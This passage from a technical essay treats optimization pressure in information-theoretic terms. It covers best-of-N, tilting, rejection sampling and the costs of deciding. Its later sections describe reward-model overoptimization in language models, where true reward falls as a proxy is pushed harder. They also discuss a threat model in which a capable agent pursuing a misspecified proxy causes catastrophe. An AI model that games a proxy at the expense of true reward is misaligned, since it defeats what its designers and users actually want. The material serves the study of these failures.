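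*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a case where a large plain divergence brings even less improvement. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find texts that a reward model, a program trained to score texts, would rate highly. They then considered a language model that outputs the best text they found 1% of the time and otherwise behaves normally. The unmodified model would produce this text with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so the divergence is 13.35 nats, but the average score rises by only about 0.026.

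Keeping only texts above a suitable score would have raised the average far more for the same divergence. The search found one extremely improbable text, but many likelier texts may score just as high. Selection bits depend on the combined probability of all texts that score at least as high, so there could be far fewer of them than that one text's probability would give.

### Selecting at equal divergence

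Tilting gives the highest expected utility for a given divergence from the default, but an agent that can only draw results from the default and compare them usually can't tilt exactly. It can instead draw until a result passes a threshold, or keep the best of N draws.

Threshold selection has the divergence needed to guarantee a result that meets the threshold, which equals the selection score of a result that just reaches it. For continuous utilities, the accepted results score 1 nat higher than this on average.

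Best-of-N multiplies the default probability of a result by N × F^(N−1), where F is again the default probability of doing no better. Its divergence is therefore the average of ln N + (N − 1) ln F over the results it picks. The average of ln F for the best of N draws is −1/N, which gives

D = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes best-of-N as a tilt on rank. Best-of-N gives exactly the tilted distribution for an agent with utility ln F and β = N − 1.

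Many papers have treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound when some outcomes have positive probability. For example, if the default is a fair coin, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 nats for 100 tosses and keeps growing with more tosses. The formula is accurate as long as the N draws are unlikely to include the same outcome twice. Ties for the best outcome also limit the divergence. If 50 of 1,000 equally likely outcomes tie for best, it never exceeds ln 20, however large N is.

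The average selection score of best-of-N is higher than its divergence. For continuous utilities, the selection scores of default results have an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat, so the score of the best result is the largest of N such numbers. We can think of them as the lifetimes of N light bulbs. The first bulb fails after 1/N on average, the next after another 1/(N − 1), and so on, until the last one has burned alone for an average of 1. The expected score is therefore

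1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N nats.

For N = 100, this is 5.2 nats, while the divergence is 3.6 nats. The difference approaches 1.58 nats as N grows, and 1 nat of it is the score an idle process would get.

The shape of the tail determines how much utility best-of-N gives up. The next table shows the gain in standard deviations when all three methods have the divergence of best-of-100:

| Utility under the default | Tilting | Best-of-100 | Threshold |
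|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Normal | 2.69 | 2.51 | 2.31 |
| Exponential | 5.48 | 4.19 | 3.62 |

With uniform utilities, best-of-100 is almost optimal. It gets 93% of the possible gain with normal utilities and 76% with exponential ones. With the power law from earlier, which has no finite standard deviation, threshold selection gains 10.2 units of utility and best-of-100 gains 15.7. Other distributions with the same divergence can give arbitrarily large gains.

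### How close is best-of-N to optimal?

Recent work on language models often judges a method by its win rate, the chance that its result beats a fresh draw from the default, with a tie counting as half a win. Win rate depends only on ranks. For continuous utilities, it is the average of F, which is uniformly distributed under the default whatever the utilities are. Every problem judged by win rate therefore falls in the top row of the table, where best-of-N does best. At 3.6 nats, both tilting on rank and best-of-100 win 99.0% of the time, and threshold selection wins 98.7%.

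Beirami and colleagues found the same order in an example with three outcomes, whose default probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-N came very close to the highest win rate possible for a given divergence, and threshold selection did worse.

Best-of-N does less well when the size of the utility counts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also uses three outcomes, with default probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and utilities of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the best outcome is rare and worth five times as much as the next. Plain best-of-N stays well below the best possible curve until N is about 50. At N = 10, it gains 0.33 in utility, while a tilted distribution with the same divergence gains 0.45.

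The paper's remedy is to choose among the N draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βu), instead of always taking the best. For a fixed β, the divergence between the resulting distribution and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The agent needs more draws for a higher β, because it can't favor an excellent outcome it hasn't drawn.

Another variation makes the number of draws random. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, take one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of further draws, and keep the best. For uniform utilities, they calculate that the divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same mean. Ordinary best-of-2 is about 0.02 nats above the minimum for its mean. The Poisson version can also reach intermediate divergences, because its average number of draws doesn't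 have to be a whole number.

Exact agreement requires utilities whose shortfall from the best has an exponential distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that a discrete version of this case comes very close. If the default has d equally likely outcomes, the divergence between best-of-N and the matching tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/d². For N = 10 and d = 100, it is about 0.00002 nats.

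*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which the agent ranks its draws by an imperfect proxy. An earlier analysis found best-of-N suboptimal for expected utility. Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal for win rate if N is well chosen. They argue that win rate is often the better standard because people usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of texts, and these comparisons may not determine a meaningful numerical utility.

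That argument is convincing when we have only comparisons, but it doesn't show that best-of-N is close to optimal for an agent that values some outcomes far more than others. For such an agent, ignoring the size of its utilities does the most harm when the tail is thick. If results are either right or wrong, the two standards agree, since a higher chance of being right improves both.

Which method ranks higher also depends on whether computation or divergence is limited. In the table, threshold selection needs 37 draws on average, against 100 for best-of-N. If we let it use 100 draws on average, we can raise the threshold so that it accepts only the top 1% of results. With normal utilities, it then gains 2.67σ, more than the 2.51σ of best-of-100, although its divergence rises to 4.6 nats. Beirami and colleagues likewise conclude that threshold selection raises utility more for a given amount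 of computation, while best-of-N raises it more for a given divergence.

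## What resource does the information cost stand for?

The free-energy account uses relative entropy as a stand-in for the effort of deciding. How well this works depends on what the agent uses up when it decides, which could be trial draws, computing time, physical energy or attention.

### Blind search

An agent can reach the tilted distribution by trial and error, without ever calculating it. In the method that Ortega and colleagues (2015) describe, called rejection sampling, the agent draws an outcome x from the default and accepts it with probability

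exp(β(u(x) − T)),

where T is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the outcome, it draws again. The accepted outcomes follow the tilted distribution exactly, because each one's default probability has been multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(βu(x)).

In the eight-outcome example with β = ln 2, this is the same selection as in the derivation of free energy. It keeps 24.9% of the default probability, so the agent needs 4.02 draws on average. The base-2 logarithm of 4.02 is 2.01 bits, almost twice the divergence of 1.04 bits.

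The two figures differ because the number of draws depends on the largest ratio q/p, while relative entropy averages the logarithms of all the ratios. Outcome 7 has a default probability of 1/8 and a tilted probability of 0.502, a ratio of 4.02. It turns up in one draw out of eight, so an agent that wants to select it half the time has to make about four draws on average. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove that no stopping rule can reduce this average, as long as the agent draws from the default and decides when to stop using only the draws it has seen. The other outcomes have lower ratios, which bring the average logarithm down to 1.04 bits.

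Relative entropy therefore gives only a lower bound on the expected number of draws in a blind search. *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun, 2017) states that this number is at least exp(D(q||p)), with the divergence in nats. The two are equal if the ratio of q to p is the same for every outcome the agent accepts. For example, ruling out the four worst outcomes takes 1 bit and an average of two draws.

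The gap can be very large. The agent in the power-law example moves 0.1% of the probability to outcomes that the default produces one time in a trillion. Its divergence is only 0.02 nats, but the largest ratio of its probabilities to the default's is a billion, so blind search would need a billion draws on average to reproduce its behavior.

If draws are the scarce resource, tilting is also not the best policy. An agent that accepts only outcomes 6 and 7 needs four draws on average, which is about as many as the tilted agent needs, but its mean utility is 6.5, higher than the tilted agent's 6.03.

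Another problem is that free energy subtracts the same amount for every bit, while each extra bit of threshold selection doubles the number of draws. If each draw subtracts the same amount of utility, the total subtracted grows exponentially with the number of bits. In an example from Ortega and Braun, an agent draws numbers between 1 and 10, keeps the highest, and loses 0.02 units of utility for each draw. The expected maximum rises more and more slowly, so the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws.

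Rejection sampling also requires the agent to know the highest utility. If it sets T one unit too high in the eight-outcome example, it still gets the tilted distribution but needs twice as many draws. Metropolis–Hastings doesn't require the highest utility, because it compares each new draw with the current choice. The agent switches whenever the new draw is at least as good, and sometimes when it is worse. However, the distribution of its choices generally only approaches the tilted distribution as the number of draws grows.

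Rejection sampling can also do worse than other methods under a deadline. Suppose the sampler has to stop after four draws and acts on its default if it hasn't accepted any of them. It uses the default 32% of the time, and its mean utility is 5.23, compared with 5.86 for keeping the best of four draws.

### What relative entropy does measure

Relative entropy is a much better measure of how long a message has to be. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same list of random draws from the default. The sender searches the list for an acceptable outcome and tells the receiver its position. Goc and Flamich prove that the entropy of this position, which is roughly the average length of the shortest message, is at least D(q||p) bits. With a suitable acceptance rule, it is at most

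D(q||p) + log₂(D(q||p) + 1) + 2.9 bits.

In the power-law example, the sender can accept the first draw 99.9% of the time, and otherwise search through about a trillion draws for an outcome worth more than a million. The search then takes about a billion draws on average, but the message is short on average because the accepted draw's position is nearly always the first and so has an entropy of about 0.05 bits.

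Relative entropy says more about the length of the search if the agent doesn't have to match the target distribution exactly. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, show that

2^((D(q||p) + 1.53)/ε)

draws are enough if no event's probability may be off by more than ε. Here D(q||p) is in bits, and the agent has to know it, as well as the relative sizes of the ratios q/p. But a small error in probability can be a large error in utility. If the power-law agent may be off by 0.1%, it can take its first draw every time, and it then loses the whole gain of about 2,000 units.

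### Computation

An agent that understands its problem doesn't have to search at random. For example, tossing 100 coins together until they all show heads would take about 10³⁰ tries, but turning over the ones that show tails takes at most 100 moves, although the divergence is 100 bits in both cases.

*Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) compares two ways to find an entry in a list. Checking the entries one by one can take as many steps as there are entries. If the list is sorted, the agent can compare its target with the middle entry, discard half the list, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million entries. Both methods narrow a million possibilities to one, a reduction of about 20 bits, but only the second takes about as many steps as there are bits.

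Structure can also help with noisy targets. Suppose an agent has to report n coin tosses and get each one right with a probability of 89%. If it draws whole reports at random and accepts or rejects them, it needs 1.78ⁿ draws on average, or about 10²⁵ for 100 tosses. *Rejection-Sampled Linear Codes for Lossy Compression and Channel Simulation* (2025) describes an earlier method for such problems that takes time proportional to n log n and still keeps the message close to its minimum length.

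A long computation can also move an agent's answer by only a few bits. Deciding whether a complicated logical formula can be made true may take years, but the answer is only yes or no. If both answers are equally likely by default, the computation moves the agent's answer by 1 bit. An hour of thought that confirms a chess player's first instinct doesn't move the player's choice at all.

Flamich and Wells consider a family of distributions over strings of M binary digits, each with a compact description and a relative entropy of at most M bits from the uniform distribution. They prove that if NP differs from RP, a standard assumption in complexity theory, no single algorithm can produce even roughly correct samples from every such description in a time that grows as a fixed power of M. Under that assumption, computing time can't in general be proportional to relative entropy, or to any fixed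 power of it. Ortega and Braun left the connection between the information cost and the time and memory that algorithms need to future work.

### Dividing by resources

Another option is to measure optimization separately from the resources it uses, then divide the first by the second. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) proposes this, and counts a large memory or a fast processor as a resource the system uses, not as part of its intelligence. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by this measure. It produced the butterfly, which human engineers can't yet build, but it needed an ecosystem of millions of species and vastly more time than engineers take.

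For blind search, the simple ratio awkwardly gives the highest score to the agent that makes no effort and takes its first draw. If utility is continuous, that agent averages 1.44 selection bits for one draw. Keeping the best of 100 draws averages 7.5 bits, or 0.075 bits per draw, and keeping the best of a million averages about 0.00002 bits per draw.

This happens because selection bits grow with the logarithm of the number of draws, while the denominator grows with the number itself. Yudkowsky also suggests asking how much prior optimization it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. Fixing the result avoids the problem, as does comparing agents that have the same resources. We still have to choose which resource to count, because one program may be faster while another uses less memory.

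### Can the agent subtract its own thinking costs?

A natural alternative to the free-energy account is to subtract computing costs from utility directly, for example one unit for each minute of thought. Ortega and colleagues argue that this leads to a regress, because working out how much thinking is worthwhile also takes thought, and the agent would have to subtract that cost too. They avoid the regress by leaving the trade-off to an outside observer.

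The regress is a real problem for an agent that tries to choose its amount of thought perfectly, but it is less serious for one that settles for a good rule. A chess program can spend a fortieth of its remaining time on each move, and this rule takes almost no time to apply. A designer can also do the optimizing in advance, as in work on "bounded optimality", by looking for the program that performs best on a given machine. The program then doesn't have to work out, while it runs, whether more thinking is worthwhile.

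The argument also doesn't support relative entropy in particular, because an observer who describes the agent from outside can subtract seconds or joules as easily as nats. The regress is a reason to distinguish the observer's description from the agent's own reasoning, but the choice of cost needs a separate argument.

### Physical work

Thermodynamics supplies one such argument, because it gives information a minimum price in energy. In Ortega and Braun's model of a gas molecule in a box, a piston slowly pushes the molecule into a fraction p of the original volume V. The pressure of one molecule in a volume v is kT/v, where T is now the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work over the whole compression gives

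W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln(1/p), with v running from pV to V.

The minimum work is proportional to the selection bits for finding the molecule in that part of the box by chance. Halving the volume takes at least kT ln 2 of work, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and compressing the gas faster takes more. Landauer's principle gives the same figure for the least heat that erasing one bit must release.

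The minimum energy per bit hardly constrains real agents. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at that minimum. A million bits of selection would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Energy limits what brains and computers can do, but they use far more than the minimum for each operation, and how much more depends on how they work.

Ortega and Braun allow for this by letting the work per bit differ between devices. They compare the molecule with a coin that should show heads, a door that should be open and a train that should face north. In each case they treat the work as the number of bits times a constant, which is far larger for the train than for the molecule.

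This seems wrong for the train, even with a suitable constant. Suppose somebody checks which way the train faces and turns it to face north if necessary. If it already faces north half the time, they turn it half the time. If it faces north only once in 1,024 times, they turn it almost every time. The average work roughly doubles, while the number of bits rises from 1 to 10. The logarithm comes from the physics of compressing a gas, and most actions aren't like that. An agent that handles both coins and trains would also need two exchange rates, but the basic free-energy formula has only one β.

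### Attention

Economists who study rational inattention use mutual information as the cost of attention, which gives testable predictions. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be correct, and a correct answer earns a reward r. Under the best policy, the odds of being correct are exp(βr) to 1, so doubling the reward should square the odds. Someone who is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) should then be right 90% of the time (9 to 1).

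The economists Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh tested such predictions in the laboratory. In one experiment, they showed people screens of red and blue balls and paid them for judging the mix correctly. People were more attentive when the reward was higher, as the general theory of rational inattention predicts, but their accuracy rose more slowly than the formula for mutual information implies.

People also made more mistakes when the two colors were nearly balanced, which mutual information doesn't predict. If the reward depends only on which color is in the majority, mutual information implies that telling 51 red balls from 49 should be no harder than telling 60 from 40. This is because it doesn't account for how similar the possible screens look.

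Economists have proposed other costs in response. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford developed costs that make similar situations harder to tell apart. Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz required a repeated measurement to cost as much as the first. Mutual information doesn't have this property. If a sensor reports a coin correctly 89% of the time, one reading gives half a bit, but a second independent reading adds only 0.21 bits because it partly repeats the first. At a fixed price per bit, the second reading would cost less than half as much, although the sensor does the same work. Dean and Neligh's results best fit a broader class of costs, which measure how much more certain people become but don't have to use Shannon's entropy.

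These experiments are evidence against mutual information as a measure of the effort that attention takes people. They don't affect the rate–utility curve, which still gives the least information any method needs to reach a given level of performance.

### A family of costs

Gottwald and Braun study the cost of decisions without assuming a particular resource. They break decisions into elementary steps. If all options are equally likely by default, each step moves some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Economists study the reverse, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, as the basic way to reduce inequality. For other defaults, each step moves probability from an option with a lower ratio q/p to one with a higher ratio.

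Any quantity that rises with every such step can serve as a cost. This gives a large family, which includes all sums of the form

Σ p(x) f(q(x)/p(x)),

where f is strictly convex and f(1) = 0. Relative entropy is the case f(t) = t log t.

Two costs in this family can rank the same pair of decisions in opposite orders. Suppose three options are equally likely by default, one agent ends with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and another ends with 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. No series of elementary steps leads from either distribution to the other. Relative entropy is higher for the first agent (0.085 bits, compared with 0.063), but the cost with f(t) = 1/t² − 1 is higher for the second.

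Relative entropy adds up over stages, as Ortega and Braun's axioms require, and Gottwald and Braun prove that it is the only cost in the family that does, up to a constant factor. For all the other sums of this form, the cost of deciding in one step is at least the total cost of deciding in stages. With f(t) = t² − 1, for instance, the cost of choosing one of eight options at once is 7, while the total cost of three successive halvings is 3.

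The same saving appears in blind search if the agent can recognize a correct half at each stage. Finding one option in a million takes a million draws on average, but 20 halvings take an average of two draws each, or 40 in all. Gottwald and Braun offer the interpretation that relative entropy might represent the part of the cost that no better strategy can remove. They leave open when a cost in the family equals a multiple of relative entropy plus a non-negative remainder, which would be what a particular method wastes.

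One of their results makes the choice of cost less important. As β rises, the tilted distribution moves away from the default and every cost in the family increases, not only relative entropy. An agent with a higher β therefore uses more of the resource, whichever of these costs measures it. The amounts still depend on the cost, so β can rank tilted agents by effort but doesn't measure how much effort each one makes.

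### Getting close enough to the best

Some models of limited agents avoid the question of resources altogether. An ε-optimal agent is satisfied with any action whose expected utility is within ε of the best. Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, show that free-energy agents meet this standard on average. The expected utility of the tilted distribution falls short of the maximum by at most

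ε = (1/β) ln(1/p(best action)).

The proof has two steps. First, expected utility is at least the certainty equivalent, (1/β) ln Z(β), because the information penalty is never negative. Second, Z(β) is at least the term for the best action, p(best action) × exp(β × highest utility).

If M actions are equally likely by default, the shortfall is at most ε = (ln M)/β. In the eight-outcome example with β = ln 2, this bound is 3 units, while the actual shortfall is 0.97. The bound falls to 0.1 when β is about 21. For utilities at least one unit apart, Braun and Ortega also give a bound that shrinks exponentially with β. At β = ln 100, that bound is 0.07, compared with 0.45 from the general formula.

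The general guarantee also holds against an opponent who removes some actions after the agent has chosen its probabilities. The agent then picks among the remaining actions, keeping their probabilities in the same proportions as before. If the opponent removes outcome 7 when β = ln 2, the agent still averages a utility of 5.06, compared with 6 for the best remaining outcome. An agent that had put all its probability on outcome 7 would have given zero probability to every remaining action.

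## What do information budgets imply for how hard a goal can be pushed?

An information budget limits how far an agent can raise the average of whatever it optimizes. If utility is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, for example, K nats of divergence can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). If the agent optimizes a proxy (a measured or learned objective that stands in for the true one), how much of the budget is useful also depends on how informative the proxy is about true utility. Divergence beyond the useful amount adds nothing or does harm. The possible harm depends on which quantity the budget limits, and researchers use "optimization pressure" for more than one quantity.

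### Three quantities with one name

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use "optimization pressure" for the divergence budget K. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use it for the inverse temperature β. The phrase would suit selection bits just as well, since Yudkowsky called them optimization power. In the eight-outcome example, the three quantities rank agents differently:

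| Agent | Average selection bits | Divergence (bits) | β with the same mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the default unchanged | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules out the four worst outcomes | 1.85 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Tilts the default with β = ln 2 | 2.28 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin between outcomes 0 and 7 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The coin tosser has the largest divergence, but its mean utility is the default's, so its matching β is zero.

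The quantities also respond differently to changes in the agent's settings. Doubling every utility while keeping β at ln 2 raises the tilted agent's divergence from 1.04 to 1.92 bits. When utilities are normally distributed, the divergence K equals β²σ²/2, so doubling β quadruples it. Soft best-of-N picks among N draws with probabilities proportional to exp(βu), and Khalaf and colleagues treat N and β as separate settings. Either one can limit the divergence. With two draws from the eight outcomes, the divergence never exceeds 0.27 bits, however high β is. If β is fixed at ln 2 instead, the divergence approaches 1.04 bits as the number of draws grows.

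### When the agent optimizes a proxy

Suppose an agent tilts its default by exp(βû), where û is the proxy and u is true utility. Differentiating the tilted distribution shows that, as β rises, expected true utility changes at the rate

Cov(u, û),

the covariance of true utility and proxy under the current tilted distribution. If the proxy is true utility itself, the covariance is a variance, so more pressure never hurts. With any other proxy, more pressure helps only while higher scores still go with higher true utility among the results the agent now gets. A positive correlation under the default guarantees only that the first small step helps.

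Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs:

| Output | Default probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 |

The proxy is nearly accurate for the three common outputs but far too high for the two rare ones. Under the default, the average true reward ("reward" is the machine-learning word for utility) is 0.31. Tilting raises it to about 0.67 at β ≈ 6, where the divergence is 1.15 nats, but by β = 20 the true reward has fallen to 0.40. With best-of-N, it peaks at 0.68 with eight draws and falls to 0.10, below the default, with a thousand.

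The peak in true reward depends on which outputs the proxy scores wrongly. Wahi's second proxy gives its highest score to the most common output, a, although a is worthless. The covariance between proxy and true reward is then negative from the start, and any amount of tilting lowers true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as optimization increases: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that these are the only possible patterns for best-of-N or tilting, for any bounded true reward. The theorem seems to need a further condition, such as that true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Suppose true reward is 0 for proxy scores below the top tenth, 1 from there up to the top thousandth, 0 from there up to the top hundred-thousandth, and 1 above that. The average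 true reward under best-of-N then rises, falls and rises again, from 0.10 with one draw to 0.95 with 50, 0.06 with 5,000 and almost 1 with a million.

A divergence budget does limit how much the proxy's average error can grow. If the errors û − u all lie within an interval of width w, Wahi shows that a budget of K nats can increase the average error by at most w√(K/2). This applies the bound for bounded utilities to the error. With w = 1, a budget of 0.02 nats allows an increase of at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound equals the full width of the interval, so it no longer rules anything out.

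The bound only limits how large the error can be, so a larger divergence need not mean a larger error. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs. All are worthless, but the proxy scores the second at 1 and the others at 0. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 is a divergence of 0.28 nats and reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.4 and 0.27 is a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the average error to 0.4.

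### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judges, and trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons between pairs of texts. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

a√K − bK,

where a and b depend on the proxy. It rises with √K at first, peaks at K = (a/2b)², and is back at its starting level at four times that divergence. They chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10.

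For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher scores, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula √K × (a − b log √K). Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Some changes to a model increase its divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior greatly. Gao and colleagues therefore advised against using K to compare how much different methods optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

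The simplest account of proxy error explains only part of this. If the proxy is true reward plus independent noise, and both are normal, then a fixed share of any gain in the proxy is real:

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, true reward should rise half as much as the proxy and never fall. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall in true reward means that either the noise has a different distribution or something else is wrong with the proxy.

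### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons did better, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model. The model has n possible responses, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is admissible, meaning it could answer the prompt, with probability p. The data are M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. The pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which responses the coming prompt will admit.

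The default policy picks an admissible response without any information about rewards, so it averages μ. An informed policy sees the comparisons and the admissible set. If its average divergence from the default is at most K nats, its gain satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two limits, and the lower one applies. The first, σ√(2K), comes from the free-energy argument for normal utilities. The second comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM are admissible on average. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than choosing the best admissible response in the data, or an unknown response if all the admissible ones in the data are below average.

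Call the gain from that ideal choice G. For any t > 0, exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(Rᵢ − μ)) over the admissible responses in the data, where Rᵢ is the reward of response i. Each of these terms averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tG) is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). Since the exponential function is convex, the average of G is then at most

ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

The lowest value over t is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), which is the second limit.

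Divergence beyond about ln(2pM) therefore produces no further gain. If every response is admissible (p = 1), 600 comparisons support at most 7.1 nats of useful divergence and a gain of 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 13.3 nats and 5.2σ. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by just over a third, and each doubling of the data adds at most 0.69 nats to the useful budget. M comparisons can contain up to M bits, but most of those bits are about responses the policy won't choose.

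Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K admissible responses from this group and picks the highest-ranked one. For large K and M, the gain is about

σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}).

The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2 when the numbers are large. The same pattern holds for noisy comparisons if the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win.

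The recommended budget K is proportional to log(pM). A factor of two in K makes a large practical difference because the number of draws in a blind search grows exponentially with K. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the suggested budget is about 6.6 nats under the achievable result and 13.3 under the upper limit. Best-of-N needs roughly two thousand draws to reach the first and more than a million to reach the second. If only 1% of responses are admissible, the range is 2 to 8.7 nats, but nobody knows what p is for a real language model.

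### Testing the logarithm of the data

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula in an updated version of Gao's experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. For each setting, they used ten proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

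They then applied each proxy to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using either best-of-N or tilting, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimization. The formula predicts that this peak rises linearly with √(log M). With noiseless comparisons, a linear fit to √(log M) accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in every setting. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, it accounts for 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit to √M and 57.1% for one to M.

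The fit of √(log M) dropped to around 95% or 96% when noise in the comparisons reversed about a third of the labels. The experiment can't always distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well without noise (99.0%) and slightly better with it. For the two larger proxies, the statistical tests favor √(log M) when the comparisons are noiseless.

These results are good evidence that more data brings steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the model's explanation. In the model, a policy gains only by choosing responses that appear in the comparisons, but the experiment used new test prompts, so the proxies had to generalize from other responses. The gold scores also weren't exactly normal. Finally, the fits concern the peak's height and don't test whether it occurs at a divergence near log(pM).

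The model doesn't explain why true reward falls after the peak. Its proxy is the average true reward of each response given the comparisons, so any policy's expected proxy score equals its expected true reward. Raising K therefore can't lower expected true reward. The warning that a larger budget risks over-optimization rests on the experiments, where proxies have other kinds of error.

### How many bits a proxy must carry

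Marklund and colleagues study a case where too much optimization does damage. A designer gives an agent a proxy for the designer's true reward. The agent then learns how its environment works and does whatever maximizes the proxy. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable. Any message that conveys the proxy, such as a set of human choices, must be at least about that many bits long.

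Acting without information can be much better than competently pursuing the wrong goal. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something worthless. Performance counts as catastrophic here if its true reward is below some threshold s, which lies between the reward from acting at random and the reward from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

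Let v be the average true reward from fully optimizing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. If full optimization of the proxy reaches the threshold s, then

information in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × D(s||v),

where D(s||v) is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that does so with probability v.

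A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability v and attainable with probability a = 1/L. We can divide the outcomes at random into L groups, of which only one turns out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in at least a fraction s of the groups. An arbitrary choice would be safe with probability v, and raising this to s takes at least D(s||v) bits per group. The groups are independent, so the total is at least L · D(s||v) bits, most of which concern groups that turn out to be unattainable.

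Suppose s is 0.5, v is 0.001 and a is one in a million. The first factor is then a million and the second is 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If a is one in a billion, it needs at least half a gigabyte. Both are ordinary amounts of data, but Marklund and colleagues expect far larger ones, because describing one outcome for an agent that runs a company's software might take terabytes, and the plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

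However, the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not directly on how long their descriptions are. For D(s||v) to reach a terabyte with s = 0.5, v would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. It could conceivably be that small if outcomes are enormous records and nearly all possible records are worthless. But the claim that the number of bits is prohibitive relies on estimates of a and v, and nobody has measured either.

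### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one outcome's reward doesn't help predict another's. Real preferences aren't like this, since somebody who dislikes one blackout dislikes the rest. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, where outcomes come in known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cluster.

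They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable together or not at all. The first factor depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 1 in 1,000. If they are attainable together or not at all, the agent can reach the cluster one time in 1,000, and the first factor is 1,000. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the factor falls to 1.6. A broad goal such as "keep the electricity on" can be achieved in many different ways, so the independent case may often be closer to the truth.

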